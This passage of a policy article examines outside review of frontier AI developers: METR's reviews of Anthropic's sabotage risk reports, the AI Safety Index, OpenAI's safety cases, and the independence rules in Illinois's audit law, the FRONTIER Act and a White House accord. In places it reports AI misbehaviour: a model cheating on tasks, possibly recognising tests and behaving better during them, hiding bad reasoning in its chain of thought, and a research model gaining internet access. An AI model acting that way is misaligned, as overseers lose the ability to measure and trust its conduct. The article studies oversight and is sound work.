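| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
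| Length of review | About ten weeks | Three weeks | About seven weeks |
| Did METR accept the conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only with the help of outside evidence |
| Effect of Anthropic's revisions | Total issues fell from 23 to 12 | METR dropped 9 issues | METR dropped 2 issues |

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample test data. METR gave the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to make its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) look acceptable. Such training could teach a model to hide bad reasoning instead of abandoning it.

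Anthropic first answered that any training pressure of this kind was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is probably the best example of what an outside reviewer with access can do. Anthropic had apparently missed the mistake, and nobody outside the company could have caught it by reading the report.

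METR also obtained permission to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. This resembles a backcheck, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mainly disputed how well Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 had harmful aims. The tests used artificial scenarios, and METR expected the model could recognise some of these as tests and behave better than usual. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed, including cheating on tasks, and suspected there might be more. It recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all staff use of its coding tool, Claude Code, rather than 10% of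 it.

Private information did not always help Anthropic. The company told METR that one experiment on hidden sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes. METR also read the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and judged that publishing them would add little to the public's understanding, though ordinary readers cannot check this.

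### A survey of 16 employees

The May 2026 review was the most critical. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey in which 16 employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 respondents could therefore have put the chance at 40%, and the results would still have shown no one who thought the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting respondents enter any percentage.

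Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only on the higher answers is risky, because any misunderstanding among the other 11 would have gone uncorrected.

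The summary was also wrong. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. One answer out of 16 would not have changed the result much, but the error favoured the company's conclusion.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. Research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the programming and experiments while humans chose the direction.

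METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable, but most of that use came after Anthropic released the model, so it cannot show that Anthropic had enough evidence at the time.

METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In the updated version, METR no longer objected to how the company presented its evidence. Someone who read only that version would have had to look in the appendix to learn about the miscounted answer. Publishing both versions is good practice, because otherwise a responsive developer can make its first draft look better than it was.

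METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later had to correct its conclusion on biological weapons after discovering that contractors had been using its models without the usual filters. METR might well have missed this too, but a review of one section gives no assurance about the others.

### Who chose METR and who paid

Anthropic chose to give METR access, and *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* describes the first exercise as practice for possible future obligations. Anthropic was free to skip a review the next time. The company's trust chose not to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, and thezvi has urged it to request one next time.

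METR does not take money from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, and it refuses any from employees of frontier developers. It does accept a significant amount of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research. Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, points out that it competes with AI companies for the same experts. METR staff who might later want a job at one of those companies could have a conflict of interest.

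Refusing fees removes the most obvious incentive in the earlier model of shading, but the value of future work, V, does not fall to zero, because METR's work depends on access that a developer can withdraw. The May review was blunt, and there is no sign that this dependence softened it.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for paying evaluators fairly, as larger and older industries do. Charity is an unreliable way to fund work that every major model needs. The reformed scheme in Gujarat also paid auditors enough to cover the work, but from a pool that the factories did not control.

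Anthropic could also veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It did not, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review never appeared. But a reviewer who needs the developer's permission to publish is not fully independent. METR says it wants to limit the company's control to removing confidential details.

Having an outside reviewer write the assessment instead of the developer can avoid some of these problems. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though the companies still had to agree to take part.

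### What the AI Safety Index measured

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies, in much less depth than METR's review of one company's arguments. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

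Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In risk assessment, the top three companies all received a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead because it ran a broader set of tests and used a wider range of outside testers. The risk assessment category has separate indicators for whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and whether it lets them check its own evaluations.

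The Future of Life Institute's grades mostly measure what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It would probably have graded Anthropic on the incorrect survey result if METR had not found the mistake. A company that is careful in private but publishes little may also get a low grade. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire, which included a question about whether outside evaluators had financial ties to the company.

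The institute's own preferences affect the scoring. Companies earn credit on one indicator for completing the institute's questionnaire, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Both indicators are defensible, but someone who disagrees with the prohibition should not treat the overall grade as a neutral measure of safety. The index is more useful for finding out which practices a company has not disclosed than for judging whether a particular model is dangerous.

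### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI began to write safety cases because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. After the incident, on 20 September 2026, it paused training of its most capable models. Eight days later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

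According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November and required a review before staff could use a research model, and again before its release. It trained frontier models without live internet access and had its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

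An outsider with access could easily check some of these claims by giving the order and timing the response. It would be harder to check whether someone would notice the problem in time to give the order, which the safety case also depends on. OpenAI also still writes the case and makes the decision. In July the Future of Life Institute had urged it to stop letting its leaders override its internal Safety Advisory Group.

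OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days before the November account, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors who will work on site. They will examine how well OpenAI's models are aligned with their intended aims, as well as its safeguards and monitoring. The rules for the pilot cover disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. Cooling-off periods could reduce the conflict of interest for reviewers who hope for a job at the company. OpenAI chose all four assessors, and it is too early to say how well any of this works.

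OpenAI also deserves credit for reporting an unwelcome finding about its own product. *Path to Astra* announced that in September the company had rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards, though a cynic could say it also advertised how capable the model was. Anthropic deserves similar credit for letting METR publish a review that called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, when it could have blocked publication.

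### Where the environmental comparison fails

What environmental regulators know about checking pollution readings is much less useful for rare catastrophes, because a second team can remeasure the dust from a chimney but not the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster. Even a long safe record reveals little about that chance. If one model had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another had a 1 in 1,000 chance, ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% likely with the first and 99% likely with the second. A safe decade would therefore barely help anyone tell which model was more dangerous.

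Environmental assessments differ only partly from AI risk reports, because they also contain forecasts that nobody can remeasure, such as the chance that a dam will fail. A second team could check parts of an AI risk report, such as how many employees gave a particular answer or what share of coding sessions the company monitors. For the overall level of risk, reviewers can only judge whether the reasoning is sound and whether the report omits an important danger.

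METR worried that Opus 4.6 could recognise when it was being tested. If it could, it might behave better during tests. A second team that repeated a test honestly might then get the same reassuring result, and the match between the two results would prove very little.

AI also has far fewer companies and experts. Gujarat had 473 factories and 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas the AI Safety Index covers nine developers. METR alone has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. The research group SaferAI had a member on the team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case, and it also developed the indicators that the index uses for safety frameworks. Reviewers who share methods and colleagues may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected reviewers, though there is nothing improper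 about these ties. Randomly dividing nine companies into two groups would not reproduce the Gujarat experiment, because differences between the companies would obscure the effect of the audits.

Outside reviews can also go out of date almost as soon as they appear. Barrett and colleagues' review of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case is dated April 2026, two months after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. METR noted in its May review that neither the review nor the section it examined applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

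Faster reviews would help, but the DeepMind case required four person-months, which suggests a limit to their speed. Barrett and colleagues argue that reviewers should also examine a developer's procedures and organisation, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. Findings about these should stay useful for longer. For example, METR's advice to let surveyed employees choose a probability below 1% will be just as useful when Anthropic surveys employees about its next model.

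## Independence rules in AI audit laws and pledges

METR could examine Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic invited it to. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The same month, members of Congress introduced a bill that would go further. In September, six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors voluntarily. All three schemes call for independent auditors but differ in what the auditors check and how they would be kept independent.

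### Two things an audit can check

Suppose a developer's safety framework commits it to test every new model on a set of hacking exercises and hold back any model that solves more than 20% of them. In a compliance audit, the auditor can check whether the developer kept to this rule by looking up when staff ran the test, what the model scored and what managers did next. A developer could pass this audit every year even if it had set its limit at 90%. In an adequacy audit, the auditor decides whether the rule is good enough by judging whether the exercises resemble real attacks and whether 20% is a sensible limit.

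Compliance is much easier to recheck than adequacy, because a second auditor can go through the same records and should reach the same answer. Adequacy is closer to what the public wants to know, but judging it leaves far more to the auditor's discretion. The accountants in the 2010 experiment favoured an imaginary employer on similar questions, where the rules gave no clear answer. An adequacy audit therefore needs a more independent auditor than a compliance audit, and it is harder to tell afterwards whether the auditor was independent enough.

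Compliance audits can also reward companies for making vague promises. xAI's framework set a precise limit on lying, so critics could easily point out that a later model exceeded it. If xAI had promised only "appropriate" testing, an auditor would have struggled to find a breach.

### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rules to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, these companies must each hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and statements about risk.

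The audit mainly checks compliance. A developer's framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, security and internal use of its models, but the developer sets the thresholds. It may also change them, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have loosened its threshold for novel weapons without failing such an audit.

An auditor would have been more useful in the disputes over xAI's and OpenAI's frameworks, where each company interpreted its own rules to allow a release. Under the Illinois system, an outside auditor would have to decide whether the release was a material deviation and explain the company's reasons for it. The decision might come many months after the release, however.

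The audit extends slightly beyond the developer's own rules. The same part of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could check whether a published risk estimate had reasonable support. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, which would probably cover most honest mistakes.

A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make the fee depend on the audit's results. The auditor must report any conflicts of interest among its staff and how it manages them, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

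These rules prevent some obvious abuses, such as a bonus for a clean report. But the Act does not define "financial interest". The audit fee cannot count as one, because the Act allows it. It is less clear whether a large consulting contract or an individual auditor's shares in the developer would count. The uncertainty about consulting could be serious, because the big accounting firms once earned most of their profits from services other than auditing. The audit rules also allow a developer to keep the same auditor indefinitely and to hire the auditor's staff afterwards. Even Gujarat's old system, which failed, made factories change auditors after three years.

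The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can stop it from copying them or taking notes away. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them, but officials cannot easily tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding.

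The law firm DLA Piper's guide *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, because it exempted unredacted audit reports they hold from public records requests. Officials might get one through a lawsuit, for example.

Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Illinois Act and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Failing to have the audit done counts as a violation. The smallest companies the Act covers take in more than $1 million a day. The audit rules set no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although a court might still hold the auditor liable under ordinary fraud law.

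A defender of the Illinois law could reasonably call it a workable first step. Until now, developers could ignore their own safety promises without breaking any law in the state. Limiting who holds the full report makes leaks less likely, and at least one outsider still sees the confidential material. The delay until 2028 gives people roughly a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law will require, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If the requirement had started sooner, firms might have done audits without knowing how.

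### The federal bill's compliance audit

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It appears to have made no further progress by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

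The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two separate audits. The first is a yearly compliance audit for any frontier developer that, over three years, has earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover a company that spends heavily but earns too little for the Illinois law to apply. The rules on financial interests and result-based pay match the Illinois law almost word for word.

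The federal bill would give the auditor better access, though, because it lists staff and computer systems as well as the "materials" that Illinois promises. METR's work shows why this matters, since Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained its models only after METR asked further questions.

The bill would also have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If those requirements were specific, a developer could no longer pass by promising almost nothing.

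The bill is unclear about whether the government would see the full compliance report. One clause gives officials access to a redacted version on request. Another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any publication they redact, which seems to include the compliance report. Congress would need to settle this, because a regulator who sees only the redacted version cannot judge the redactions.

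### Licensed organizations for the largest developers

The bill's second audit, an adequacy audit, would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess continually whether the developer's framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

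Under the bill, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh it, taking into account the size and probability of both. If a model would bring benefits of $20 billion and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, its benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of disaster is below 2%. If the developer persuades the IVO that the benefits are $40 billion, the limit rises to 4%. A developer could therefore pass by exaggerating the benefits as well as by playing down the danger. Some weighing of this kind is hard to avoid, since no useful technology is free of risk, and officials do much the same when they approve a mine. But a second assessor cannot remeasure either the benefits or the chance of disaster.

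The developer chooses its own licensed IVO. The bill does not repeat the ban on result-based pay for IVOs, but the Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and could include such a ban. An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and report where its money comes from. The independence test may be awkward to apply to an organization whose main income is fees from AI developers.

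Some of the bill's other clauses are much stronger than anything in the Illinois law. The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The mining consultants Bainton and Kung interviewed described managers softening drafts before anyone outside saw them. Simultaneous delivery would make that harder, though a developer could still press for changes while the IVO was writing. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must send a supplementary report within seven days.

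The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is the closest any of these American schemes comes to a backcheck. In Gujarat, however, auditors knew that someone would repeat a random 20% of their readings, whereas the bill sets no minimum and leaves the choice to an official. It also doesn't require a different IVO to do the repeat assessment, so the first IVO could end up checking its own work, which it would have every reason to confirm.

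An IVO may not knowingly misrepresent anything in a report. The bill's fines apply only to developers, but an IVO can lose its licence, for example if it approved a developer whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate. This ground doesn't apply if the IVO identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer failed to carry out. The exception is clever because it makes warning a developer safer for the IVO than staying silent. But it might also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

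A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its deliberate misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Even then, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO knowingly approved a dangerous model and this led to a $10 billion cyberattack that injured nobody, the victims could not recover any of their losses from the IVO.

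The best argument for this immunity is that few organizations would apply for a licence if one mistake could lead to a claim hundreds of times their annual income. That justifies protecting honest mistakes, but it is a much weaker reason to protect an IVO that lies. Congress could remove immunity for lying without exposing careful assessors to ruinous claims.

If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model. For less urgent problems, the developer has to explain what it is doing about the IVO's recommendations. The bill sets no fine for a developer that declines to follow them, although the Under Secretary's regulations could require corrective action.

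The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent IVOs are, whether there are enough of them, and what barriers there are to a "competitive" market. The reports could reveal a problem early, but someone else would have to act on them. With more IVOs competing, a regulator could bar a dishonest one and developers would still have others to use, but they would also have more chance of finding a lenient one.

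The bill would also block states from imposing their own rules on frontier audits. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the Illinois, California and New York laws as the kind this clause targets. Supporters want one national standard so that developers do not face differing state laws. Giving up state rules could be worthwhile in the case of the biggest companies, because an IVO would have to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. However, that duty starts only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on a client. If licensing took several years, those companies would face only the compliance audit in the meantime.

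### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four "layers". Each company will set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

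The external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so the audit measures compliance with internal standards that the public may never see. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires publication.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

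The pledge originally had no deadlines. In early December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company will also form its internal safety team and announce a timetable for its technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a first board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

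Under the accord, the companies agreed to hire auditors a month before the audit standards are due. Hiring early could help, because an experienced auditor can point out when a proposed standard is too vague to test. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge its own work. The companies could avoid this by using one firm for advice and another for the audit, but they did not agree to this in the accord.

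Speed is the main argument for the accord. It should produce signed contracts with auditors a year before the Illinois requirement begins, without a long fight in Congress. The board committee is also sensible, since the managers responsible for a release can easily ignore an auditor who reports only to them. But the committee's directors still have a duty to the company, which profits from releasing models. The signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law. A year of voluntary audits could show legislators what is practical, if the companies publish enough about them.

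### Other states and the European Union

California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither state's law has an equivalent to Illinois's audit requirement. California and New York's approach is cheaper and avoids giving official approval to a weak audit, but readers have to take the developer's word for what it publishes.

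Virginia is approaching IVOs more cautiously. According to DLA Piper, a recent state law directs officials to study whether an IVO system is feasible and what effect it would have. The study could be especially informative if it included a trial in which two organizations, one chosen by the developer and one by the state, assessed the same model. If the developer's chosen organization gave consistently milder assessments across several models, that would be direct evidence that who picks the assessor affects the result.

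The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, provides for outside testing of models rather than audits of companies. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, to assess models that could cause harm on a very large scale. They may skip the outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a suitable one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. They agree to send any outside evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office and explain why they chose those evaluators or used none.

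The exceptions are defensible because repeating every outside test after a trivial update would waste experts' scarce time, and an unqualified evaluator could give false reassurance. But the developer is the first to decide whether an exception applies, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. The code also requires the developer itself to review each year whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework.

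Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Such evaluations could serve the same purpose as a backcheck, although the Commission does not have to do them regularly.

### The schemes compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | White House accord | EU code of practice |
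|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Bill | Bill | Voluntary pledge | Voluntary code backed by a binding law |
| What do outsiders judge? | Compliance with the Act and the framework | Compliance with the framework | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | Whether controls work as the company intends | How dangerous the model is |
| Who selects them? | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer |
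| Who pays? | Developer | Developer | Not stated; presumably the developer | Not stated; presumably the developer | Not stated; presumably the developer |
| Is the fee fixed? | No, but it cannot depend on results | No, but it cannot depend on results | No | No | No |
| Does anyone recheck the findings? | Not required | Not required | If the Under Secretary orders it | Not required | The Commission may test the model |
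| Who sees the full report? | Developer | Developer; unclear for the government | Developer and federal government | Developer, including its board committee | Developer and AI Office |
| What happens to a false auditor? | No specific penalty | No specific penalty | Can lose its licence; largely immune from lawsuits | No stated penalty | No penalty in the code |

None of the schemes guarantees any of the four features that the economists tested together in Gujarat. The developer selects the auditor under all of them, and nobody fixes the fee in advance or rewards accuracy. Repeat checks are possible under the IVO system and in Europe, but only at an official's discretion. The Gujarat results are therefore not evidence that any of these schemes will work.

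The comparison is a little unfair to the IVO system. Unlike Gujarat's reform, it requires assessors to warn the government about an imminent danger, and the government can then stop the model.

### The hope of being rehired

A ban on result-based pay stops a developer from offering an auditor $3 million for a clean report and $1 million for a critical one, but the developer can still decide whether to hire the auditor again next year based on what the report said.

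Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $4 million a year from one developer and could keep the work for five more years, for a total future profit of $20 million. As in the earlier example of a consultant, let the chance of keeping the client be 90% after a favourable report and 40% after an honest adverse one. Giving the favourable report instead of the honest one then raises the auditor's expected future profit by (0.9 − 0.4) × $20 million, or $10 million, even though this year's fee is the same either way. The developer can choose a different auditor next year without ever making a threat, and neither the Illinois law nor the federal bill requires it to explain why.

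Developers may also be able to find out in advance how strict an auditor is. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before the Illinois requirement begins, so that they can fix problems early. This is sensible and could make the companies safer, but a developer could also try two or three firms privately, then hire the most lenient one for the audit it has to publish.

Licensing gives the auditor more to lose. If an IVO had three clients like this one, losing its licence would cost it up to $60 million. Shading would stop paying once the chance of losing the licence passed one in six ($10 million divided by $60 million). The government would probably have to order repeat assessments fairly often to make the risk that high, because most false reports about a rare danger will never be exposed by a disaster.

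An auditor's reputation also offers some protection. Investors and business customers may distrust a clean report from a lenient auditor, so a developer with nothing to hide might pay more for a strict auditor. This works best when outsiders can compare auditors' past findings with what later happened, but they will have little to compare because reports are redacted and catastrophes are very rare.

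### Auditors who call for auditor rules

The strongest published criticism of the accord comes from Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells cybersecurity assessments. She objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her article discloses that Schellman provides the kind of accredited AI assurance she discusses.

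Her criticism is correct about the accord's four layers, which anyone can check. She also gives a good example of how an audit can mislead without containing a false statement. An evaluator accepts a narrow scope, tests what is inside it and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Professional evaluators probably know such tricks better than legislators do.

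Her financial interest matters more for the remedies she proposes. She asks for minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. These would probably improve the audits. They would also favour established firms over newcomers, and none of them would stop a developer from choosing and paying its own assessor. A firm with a good sales team could lose business if someone else chose the assessor, so legislators should not expect the audit industry to propose that change.

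## Ways to stop developers choosing their own auditor

Developers see outside assessment as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by an industry body whose members are frontier developers, recommends outside assessors "where appropriate" and lets each company decide when to bring them in and how deeply they look. It fairly points out that few organizations can do the work, that repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that some tests depend on secrets a company can't safely share. These are good reasons to choose an auditor carefully, but none requires the developer to make the choice.

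OpenAI published a policy framework in 2026 that would give outside assessors an important role. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that OpenAI explained how federal law should override state law in far more detail than who the assessors would be. Others have tried to specify who they should be.

### Professional rules for auditors

The mildest reform lets developers keep choosing and paying their auditors, but regulates the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits, and a strict separation between auditing and consulting. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) set stricter rules for more thorough audits.

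| Level | Length | Rough cost | Main rules on independence | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Disclosure of conflicts | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods, varied income, disclosed terms | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Someone other than the developer pays | Possibly early 2027 |
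| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Several independently selected teams | Possibly late 2027 |

At the first level, auditors mostly test a model from outside. At the second, they also repeat some of the developer's own tests and interview staff. These checks could expose cherry-picked results but probably not a determined fraud. At the third level, auditors can examine any part of the company. At the fourth, they look for deliberate deception, using unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

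Developers stop paying their auditors only at the third level, which may not be feasible for some time. Until then, auditors can hope that a favourable finding will get them rehired, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledged. They called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, but did not recommend one because there was so little evidence about which would work.

The proposed limit on how much an auditor can depend on one client is also hard to apply. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees may count as a threat to its independence. If there were six frontier developers and an auditor worked for all of them, at equal fees and with no other clients, each would supply about 17% of its income. An auditor with only two of them would have to earn 70% of its income elsewhere to keep each at 15%. Brundage and colleagues, who proposed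 the limit, accept that it may have to be higher for AI.

Evaluators have started writing rules for themselves. METR, RAND, Transluce and several others founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 and published a standard called AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose who did an evaluation, what it examined, how much access they had, what limits applied to publication, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Their pay may not depend on the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to study existing evaluation projects. The researchers could not see the contracts, so they judged independence from public information.

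Someone therefore needs the power to check the disclosures. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. The new body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and it could withdraw accreditation from firms that had done poor work. This would make a false report riskier without changing who pays for the audit. But the body would need legal powers, which Brundage and colleagues expect may take time to get.

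### Verifiers that compete for developers

Under a more ambitious plan, the government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license several private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Each developer would then pay one of these bodies to oversee it. Gillian Hadfield developed this idea, which she called "regulatory markets". In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in which a developer that met a licensed body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned the idea into model legislation.

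Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, whereas private bodies could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He would have them oversee whole companies because developers update their models almost every week. The independent verification organizations (IVOs) in the FRONTIER Act are based on similar ideas. California also set up a system for recognising IVOs in September 2026, though developers do not have to use one (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026).

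Verifiers may compete for developers' business by being lenient. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop around for a good rating. Legal protection would give developers a stronger reason to choose a lenient verifier. Suppose one verifier asks for $30 million of safety work, another asks for $5 million, and both can give the developer the same protection. The developer saves $25 million by choosing the second, even if both charge the same fee.

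Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that is too lenient. Weil, a law professor, doubts this would work, arguing that a government with enough expertise to second-guess verifiers' technical judgments would have much less reason to use them. This overstates the problem a little, because checking a sample of finished assessments takes fewer people than doing them all. In the September 2026 essay *Send Them In*, Leicht also thinks it is easier to oversee evaluators than the training of frontier models. But the government would still need some experts of its own, and would have to be willing to close a verifier that the biggest developers like.

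### Compulsory insurance

Weil would replace the independent verification organization (IVO) with an insurer. The law would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Before setting a price, the insurer would assess the developer's models and safety practices, or hire specialists to do so, and it could make continued cover depend on fixing a problem. An insurer that underestimated a danger would have to pay the resulting claims, whereas an IVO that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

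Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring caused fires. Today manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because an appliance's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want a strict test. But a cyberattack by an AI model could hurt people who have never dealt with its developer. The Institute for Law and AI, where Weil is a fellow, adds that insurers gain by preventing losses as well as by predicting them. Car insurers, for example, pay for safety training and use devices that monitor how people drive.

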